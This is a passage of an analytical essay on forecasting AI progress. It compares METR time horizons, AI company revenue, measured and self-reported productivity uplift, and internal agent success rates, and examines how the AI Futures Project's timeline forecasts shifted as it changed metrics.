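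METR's exponential trend remains despite the flat stretch. The researchers also used each model's results on every task to estimate its general ability on a scale with no units. With a suitable zero and unit, these estimates explain 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons. METR's chart can therefore be read as a chart of general ability with its axis labeled in units of time. These labels are good above 30 minutes but poor between 2 and 30 minutes.

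This matters more for forecasts beyond the range of the data than for the past. The longest tasks in the reanalysis took about 30 hours, so a forecast of month-long tasks extrapolates both the trend in ability and the relationship between human time and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why that relationship must stay straight. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, models will pass both thresholds at almost the same time. If they are much harder, perhaps because they require judgment or coordination that shorter tasks do not, the horizon could stop growing for a long time even while ability keeps rising at the same rate. Testers can find out which is true only by building such tasks and seeing which models complete them.

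## The case for revenue and measured speed-up at work

Customers use AI for work that no benchmark covers, and what they pay is a measure of how useful they find it. A company that renews its subscription has judged the product on its own messy work, by its own idea of success. Revenue also has no maximum, so it cannot saturate, and neither can uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a worker or a team. Both quantities are closer than test scores to what many forecasts are about, since revenue is itself an economic effect and uplift among AI researchers affects how fast AI improves. But many things besides model ability can change them.

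### What moves revenue

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the annualised rate for the first months of 2026 at eightfold. Most of this acceleration may come from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. The table shows the effect for two imaginary companies that start with revenues of 80 and 20.

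| Year | Company growing 3.5-fold | Company growing 10-fold | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| 1 | 280 | 200 | 480 | 4.8× |
| 2 | 980 | 2,000 | 2,980 | 6.2× |
| 3 | 3,430 | 20,000 | 23,430 | 7.9× |

Neither company speeds up at any point. Todd considers it an open question whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it earns most of the industry's revenue.

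In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project forecasts revenue from AI ability instead of from the date. It finds that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI, which at 14 points a year is 8.6-fold annual growth. If a chip shortage slowed the ECI's rise, forecast revenue would grow more slowly too. The forecaster still has to guess how much a company would earn when its AI could replace its programmers. If that guess is ten times too low, the forecast is 15 ECI points, or about 13 months, too early.

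The group notes that this fit doesn't account for a company selling more by giving customers a larger share of its computing power, or earning more on each sale by raising its margin. A company that raised customers' share from half to three quarters could serve 50% more use with the same model. AI Futures Project forecasters allow for such effects by judgment. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expect growth to slow soon and use five- to sevenfold a year as the current rate.

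Todd thinks prices are more likely to understate the value of AI than to overstate it, because competition from free open models forces companies to charge less. Commenters on the AI Futures Project post similarly argued that if several companies have equally good models, revenue could stay low however capable the models become. Another commenter objected that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so revenue could keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

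In October 2026 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, according to *The Wire* (2026) from the prediction-tracking site AI Forecast Ledger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the ECI that same month, so weak models explain at most part of the shortfall. Revenue is the obvious metric for forecasting AI companies' income or how much computing power they can afford, but it is a much less direct guide to when AI can do a programmer's job.

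### Why the uplift model subtracts one

Uplift is a more direct guide to that question. The AI Futures Project uses it to forecast the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The group prefers uplift to the time horizon mainly because the threshold is clearer.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If uplift had always grown exponentially, it would have been below 1 in the past, which would mean that AI slowed work down before anyone used it. Forecasters therefore extrapolate (uplift − 1), the extra output that AI makes possible, which can grow exponentially from near zero.

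In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used three inputs: a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at the AC milestone, and a 5-month doubling time for (uplift − 1).

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

The extra output has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028.

The group's full model has a median of 32x. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AI could do some coding tasks despite being less efficient at them than people. Using 32x instead would delay the date by less than four months.

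Suppose AI does part of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. If people still do half of the original work, the uplift is 2x. At 20x they do 5%, and at 32x about 3%. One commenter objected that a company might still need people for that small remainder, for instance if it consists of deciding what to build. In that case, no speed-up of human programmers would show that AI can work without them. A reply argued that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much is left. That is plausible for most of the work, but the last few percent may be a different kind of work.

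### How large is uplift now?

The forecast depends much more on the current uplift than on the threshold. With the 20x threshold and a start in August 2026, the dates are:

| Uplift now | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 5 months | Date, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | 4.25 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
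| 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The two lowest values come from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In an earlier round, tasks took 19% longer with AI. This time, the ten developers who returned from that round took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. These savings correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both 95% intervals include a 9% slowdown.

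METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The records were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

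The 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff about Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. METR (2026) describes it as a Slack poll of 130 people. The AI Futures Project calls the 4x a geometric mean, while Kwa (2026) calls it a median. Such self-reports have been badly wrong before. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

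Even an accurate report of how much faster someone works may not measure how much more value they produce. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the gap is that people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. An AI might build a data dashboard 20 times faster than its user could, but if the project hardly needed a dashboard, the user has gained little. METR thinks even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

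Kwa's estimate for Anthropic starts from code instead of opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work gives

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This assumes that AI does not help with the other half. The result barely changes if coding and other research can replace each other more or less easily than the formula assumes. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. It falls to roughly 1.8x to 2.1x if AI-written code also takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

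The evidence makes 2x a reasonable starting value, though perhaps a low one for Anthropic. The experiment is the most rigorous source, but it covers older models and developers outside the AI companies. The staff survey covers the right people, but nobody checked their answers.

### How fast is uplift growing?

The doubling time is based on even less data. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. The extra output grew from 0.25 to 3 times the baseline, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the ECI. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

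The two surveys are hard to compare because the 1.25x is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is an average from the larger poll. The group argues that staff probably exaggerate, but that this affects the growth rate only if they exaggerate more over time. That holds if they overstate the extra output by a constant factor. But if they overstate the uplift itself by 20% in both surveys, the true values are 1.04x and 3.3x, and the extra output doubled every 1.2 months instead of every two. The extra output is the uplift minus 1, so when uplift is close to 1, small errors in it greatly change the growth rate.

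METR's survey implies much slower growth. Its median respondent put the value gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, so the extra output doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the gain would reach 20x in August 2028. But the same respondents expected only 2.5x by March 2027, implying a doubling time of about 20 months. Most of them work outside the leading AI companies, so their uplift may grow more slowly than that of Anthropic's staff.

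### From faster workers to faster progress

A company whose researchers work twice as fast doesn't necessarily make progress twice as fast. Experiments also need computing power, and giving researchers better tools does not create more of it. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed-up of progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, a 2.8x uplift speeds up progress about 1.8x, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5x uplift.

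People can be a bottleneck too. AI Forecast Ledger cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of explosive AI progress, thinks we should expect the same in AI research by default. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. According to Narayanan, they release software moderately faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear. People still do the work that is hard to specify as tasks, and that work limits the pace of the whole process.

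Forecasters can skip these steps and measure the pace of progress directly. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

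The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

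Some of the data came from unreleased internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. When the recent internal models are included, the faster pace continues after the jump.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, so they moved their forecasts earlier. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7x speed-up would require a researcher uplift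 of about 2.6x, which is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code. The two estimates use different data, but both come from one company.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential material could help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reports finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but readers who want to extend the trend need that analysis most.

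Anthropic's own public estimate was more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a public document in August the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

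The redactions are a reason for caution, and METR's finding that AI caused most of the change rests on judgment. The public evidence has a weakness too, because benchmark results cannot show that an index point gained in 2024 represents as much ability as one gained in 2026. METR's assessment is still the best available evidence on the pace of progress inside an AI company, because METR saw data that no outside forecaster has.

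### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can also record how often their agents finish the work researchers give them. Naam uses such records to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam converts the ECI scores of the companies' models into METR time horizons at 80% success. These horizons are 33 times as long as the one Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one derived from Google's.

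Naam also gives a larger gap for 1 September 2026. On that date, the best models had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimates of the internal horizon were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark-based horizon was therefore 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google estimate. Naam's other, smaller ratios are fairer because they use the same models for both horizons.

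OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), the main source for this argument, covers agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments and the company's own version of the ECI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. If success falls with task length as in the example curve for METR's method, the agents' 50% horizon is a little over two hours. METR's November update gave recent models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week, roughly 17 times as long. OpenAI's figure therefore supports Naam's claim of a large gap, though the gap looks smaller at 50% success than at 80%.

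Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a result of only 46% on tasks of a few hours, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at many shorter ones, especially when nobody has defined them well.

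A stricter standard of success probably explains part of the gap. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. An agent whose solutions pass the tests 80% of the time would then produce acceptable work about 40% of the time.

Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to compare with real work. Converting index scores into hours magnifies small errors, but the comparison with METR's working week doesn't require that conversion and still leaves a large gap.

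Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI. Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The two companies' best public models have nearly equal ECI scores, so the objection holds only if Anthropic has much better unreleased models or uses its models much more effectively. METR's assessment makes some advantage plausible, but the published part doesn't show one anywhere near 33-fold.

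The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes delegate work that nobody could finish, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On the same example curve, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, but the 50% horizon only to two thirds. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain why the gap is larger at 80% success, and could account for much of the 33-fold gap there, but only a small part of the 17-fold gap at 50%.

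For a forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which means a delay of about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

The record covers only four months, and the tasks changed during that time. OpenAI's September report says that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If they handed over the easy two-hour tasks first and the harder ones later, the success rate on two-hour tasks could stay flat while the agents improved. To separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks, a company would have to give its new models the same tasks it gave the old ones.

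AI can also speed up work substantially when its success rate is low. Suppose a researcher delegates every three-hour task to an agent that completes 46% of them, spends 20 minutes checking each result, and redoes the failures by hand. The average task then takes just under two hours of the researcher's time, an uplift of about 1.5x. Internal horizons of a few hours are therefore consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic. They are a better guide than uplift to how much work AI can do unsupervised, but a worse one to how much faster people work with it.

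## What happened when forecasters changed the quantity

Between December 2025 and November 2026 the AI Futures Project first forecast from time horizons, then gave most weight to uplift, and then relied mainly on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its forecast dates moved earlier with each change. When forecasters switch metrics and move their date earlier at the same time, AI may have progressed faster than they expected. But the new metric may also run on a different scale, or the forecasters may have changed their minds about a threshold, and neither of these would be new information about AI.

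### Four reasons for a change

Forecasters most often change the quantity because a test stops distinguishing between the best models, as happened with MMLU and SWE-bench Verified. The test's scores are still good evidence about the years when models were spread across the middle of its range. To continue the record, the forecaster has to link those scores to scores on a harder test.

Sometimes a metric still works but its growth rate changes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about version 1.1 of METR's measurement, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original seven-month doubling time. A forecaster can keep the metric and refit the trend. A second metric is still a useful check, because the change might come from METR's choice of tasks. The post cited a similar acceleration in the ECI.

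The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of the companies' compute that they could no longer expand it cheaply. METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months, from November 2026, shows no slowdown so far. According to one reader, the trend looks different at 80% success, where horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3, and then returned to their earlier slope at a higher level. The choice of success rate therefore affects whether the change looks permanent, and the AI Futures Project uses an 80% horizon for its own threshold.

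Data on a quantity can also stop while the quantity keeps growing. This happened with training compute. Costa found no compute estimate for any closed 2026 release in the sample. A forecaster who stops extrapolating compute for this reason has learned nothing new about AI, so the change alone is no reason to change a forecast date. Continuing with only the models whose compute is still public could be worse than switching, because developers of open models publish far more and the line would gradually become a trend in open models.

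Finally, a metric may have a good trend and recent data but no clear threshold. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project called this a huge weakness of its time horizon method. It was unclear which finite horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up its human programmers. A new metric solves this problem only if its threshold is easier to identify.

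### Epoch's test for a change of slope

A few data points can make a trend appear to bend by chance. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola. Between them were a line with a bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that steepen gradually. For the time horizon, an upward bend means the doubling time is getting shorter.

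Flexible curves usually fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch judged them by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the record (for the ECI, models up to June 2024) and measured the error of its predictions for the following six months. Then it added the next data point, refitted the curve and measured again. Statisticians call this expanding-window cross-validation. It also repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

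The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

This is good evidence that the slope changed, but it doesn't settle which curve to extend. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well, and Epoch could not determine a growth rate precisely. Extending the line for reasoning models gives steady progress at the new rate, while extending a steepening curve gives more progress each year than the last. Epoch also chose its eight curves in 2026, when reasoning models were well known. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to include the winning pair of lines.

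On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch offers two explanations. The first is that companies may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks that allow few attempts and no tools. In that case, the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of work they train for, and forecasts of other work should use a slower trend. The second is that the test may have too little data to show a bend, since it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Epoch warns that the three accelerating metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

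### Joining an old measure to a new one

Linking compute to time horizons depends on models with both measurements, which are scarce. Costa's audit, which covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, has compute estimates for 43 and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. None of the 35 open models has a time horizon, though all have compute estimates, and most closed systems have no compute estimate.

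Costa notes that a line through these seven systems looks smooth but cannot show whether compute, algorithms, data or more effort at test time produced the gains. Costa selected the 62 systems, so the shares describe only this sample. Testers could narrow the gap fairly easily by running METR's tasks on open models. Costa recommends keeping a panel of open models and testing it repeatedly.

Even two versions of the same test can give different doubling times for the same models. Costa compared the horizons of seven models in METR's original version and in version 1.1, using base-2 logarithms so that one unit is one doubling. If the new version had lengthened every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the new horizons against the old ones would have a slope of 1, and both versions would give the same doubling time. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so five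 doublings on the old version correspond to about six on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old version therefore becomes 5.8 months on the new one.

METR considers the new tasks better, so the shorter doubling time may well be closer to the truth. But a forecaster who compares an old doubling time with a new one without accounting for the change in tasks will mistake part of the difference for faster progress.

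Links between tests depend even more on the forecaster's choices. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning. Costa used four scales to compare six models' scores on the two tests. The probit scale is similar to the logit but assumes a slightly different S-shaped curve.

| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.98 |
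| Probit | 1.04 |
| Percentage points | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

On the logit scale, models improved by about the same amount on both tests, but on the logarithmic scale they improved twice as much on MMLU-Pro. A forecaster who joined the two records could therefore find either steady progress or a sudden acceleration in the same six pairs of scores, depending on the scale. The logit and probit are more natural choices for scores with a minimum and a maximum, but Costa points out that this doesn't make either uniquely correct.

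Six or seven shared models are also too few to detect moderate distortions. With samples this small, an analyst has an 80% chance of noticing a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models for METR's two versions and 23 for the two MMLU tests, if the new models were as noisy and as widely spread in ability as the old ones. Choosing models from across the whole range of scores could reduce these numbers. A 10% distortion matters because it would change a seven-month doubling time to 6.4 months and move a forecast ten doublings ahead by about half a year.

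### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published reasons for its revisions, so readers can see what each change contributed. Its latest headline target is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast | Metric | Target | Median |
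|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Time horizon, original version | AC | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Time horizon, version 1.1 | AC | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Uplift, revenue and time horizon | AC | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Measured acceleration at Anthropic, with several extrapolations | SAR | All forecasters: probably in 2027 |

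AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier. They switched to METR's version 1.1 and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo alone lowered the threshold for AC from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

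They do not say how many months each change contributed, but a rough calculation is possible for Kokotajlo. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 2.4 hours if it was a fifth of the 50% horizon, as is typical. From there, a horizon of three working years is 11.3 doublings away, and a horizon of one working year is 9.7 doublings away.

| Change | Months earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's new tasks (doubling time from 5.5 to 4.6 months) | 11 |
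| New models and further analysis (from 4.6 to 4 months) | 6 |
| Lower threshold (from three years to one) | 6 |

The 4.6 months come from dividing 5.5 by Costa's slope of 1.206. On this estimate, nearly half of the revision came from changing the test and about a quarter from a judgment about the threshold. This split is very uncertain, because at the ends of Costa's interval the new tasks would account for as little as one month or as much as 17. The total of 23 months is also more than Kokotajlo's actual revision, probably because the group's full model lets growth speed up, which shortens the whole wait.

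### Do three methods make a confirmation?

In August, Lifland and colleagues made three separate estimates of the date of AC, one each from time horizons, uplift and revenue, then combined them with most weight on uplift. Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five.

The new metrics can explain little of Kokotajlo's change, because all three methods gave "basically the same answer", and time horizons alone would have led to almost the same date. Most of the change must have come from updated inputs, changes to the model and judgment. The group does not say how much each contributed. It did clarify that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which it had previously been inconsistent about.

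Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, since test results, staff surveys and company sales are different kinds of data. But the forecasters use each method only to estimate the effective compute, or the equivalent ECI score, at which AC arrives. They then convert each estimate into a date using the same model, with the same assumptions about chips, staff and AI's contribution to research.

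Suppose the three methods put AC at ECI scores of 179, 181 and 183. The August model started at 161 and rose by 15 points a year, so at a constant rate AC would be 14 to 18 months away. If the true rate were 10 points a year, AC would be 22 to 26 months away. The three forecasts would still be close together, but all would be about eight months too early.

The inputs also overlap. METR supplied both the time horizons and the experiment that Kokotajlo used to set a lower bound on uplift. The forecasters used the ECI to project revenue, and Anthropic's version of it to adjust the doubling time of uplift. Costa found a similar dependence in the public record, where METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit.

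The same people also chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing. But Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting the uplift parameters.

Close agreement can be a warning sign. Three independent estimates, each with a standard error of one year, would span about 20 months on average. Errors of about a year are realistic, since a tenfold error in the revenue threshold alone moves the date by about 13 months. If the estimates nearly coincide, either the forecasters were lucky or the estimates were not independent.

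Kokotajlo cited the group's *AI 2027* scenario as further support. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, though their February estimates ranged from 58% to 84% depending on how they averaged the predictions. By August their estimate was 70–90%. AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The February range gives dates from about May 2027 to April 2028, which is wide enough to agree with many other forecasts.

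Changing metrics also did little to resolve the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their medians for AC were about two years apart in December, April and August. When a commenter pointed out that their forecasts for a later milestone weren't converging either, Lifland agreed this was "somewhat concerning". Both had access to the same data and used the same model, so their disagreement must come mostly from the judgments they put into it.

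### The surprise in November

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic gave the group a reason to revise its forecasts again. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, Anthropic's version of the ECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR reported. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this gives the group's speed-up factor of 1.7. The ends of METR's plausible range would give factors of 1.2 and 2.6.

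In August, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Agreement among the three methods did not make this error less likely, because all three used the model's assumptions about AI's contribution to research. The forecasters had made those same assumptions more cautious in December 2025.

New data played a much larger part in the November revision than in the earlier ones. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence, although much of the evidence for AI's 80% share is confidential. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that more compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR concluded that training compute does not explain the change, but this does not rule out compute for experiments.

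The group calculated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste, the judgment needed to choose and interpret experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the extra uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
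| Exponential trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The latest date comes from self-reported uplift, the method most similar to the one given the most weight in August. Kokotajlo had then given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so a forecast from uplift alone would have moved by about half a year. The rest of the revision depended on METR's assessment and the new methods. The February date is the hardest to rely on because few of the August model's runs had reached a 1.7x speed-up by November, so the forecast depends on the model's least likely runs. The group's explanations of why the model was wrong are still preliminary.

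In August, Kokotajlo's headline date was November 2027 for AC. Three months later, it was 2027 for SAR, which is a more demanding target because the AI has to direct research as well as write code. The change of target makes the revision look smaller than it was, since Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved from around the end of 2028 to 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thought many people were reacting late to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said, and asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's index.

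Tadepalli objects mainly to the group's forecast for a later target, a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's evidence covers only AI research, and progress in other fields might depend on data that takes time to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly treats the report as strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The change of metric is therefore easier to justify for SAR than for white-collar work in general.

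### Telling a justified change from a convenient one

A change of metric is more credible if forecasters explain what is wrong with the old one before they know what date the new one will give. A reply under the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, apparently by one of the forecasters, had already said that a solid uplift trend would be much better than METR's trend, and that revenue might also work. This makes it less likely that the group chose these metrics for their results. But even when the metric is named in advance, a forecaster who is free to choose the current uplift, its doubling time and the threshold can still move the date by years.

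Forecasters should also keep calculating the old forecast with new data for a while, so that readers can see how much of a revision comes from changing the metric. The AI Futures Project did this in August, when its website let readers switch between uplift, revenue and time horizons. In November it reported the uplift forecast even though that forecast gave a later date than the others. Both forecasts have to be for the same target, so a forecaster who changes the target has to give the old forecast for the new target, as the group did for SAR.

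Measuring the same models with both metrics is the best way to check that they track the same progress, but such measurements are rarest for the metrics closest to real work. METR could retest old models on its new tasks, but nobody can now measure how much GPT-4 would have sped up Anthropic's staff in 2023 under the conditions of a 2026 survey. The switch from time horizons to uplift therefore relies more on argument than on data, and the forecast should have a wider margin of error than either trend would suggest.

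It also helps to ask whether the forecaster would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way. The AI Futures Project's record is fairly good here, since its December 2025 model moved the dates years later. Its grading of *AI 2027* is a harder case. The scenario's biggest numerical miss was its prediction of how prominent AI would become with the public. The survey chosen to measure this showed no increase, but the forecasters felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure.

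One commenter trusted the survey more than the forecasters' impression, since the forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One of the forecasters agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the measure chosen in advance. The group kept the miss on that measure in its August estimate. There is a good argument for leaving public attention out of the calculation, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people notice it. But that argument was available before the survey results came in, and acting on it afterwards would have brought the forecast date forward.

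## How many different forecasts the same data allow

A forecaster who drops a measure after seeing its result can notice doing so, but most of the choices that shape a forecast are harder to notice. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described how an honest researcher can reach an unreliable result with a single analysis, a problem they called the garden of forking paths. The researcher looks at the data, then makes reasonable decisions about which cases to include and what to compare. With slightly different data, the same researcher would have made other reasonable decisions and might have reported a different finding with equal confidence. The usual margin of error is calculated as if the analysis would have been the same whatever the data looked like, so it makes the result seem more certain than it is.

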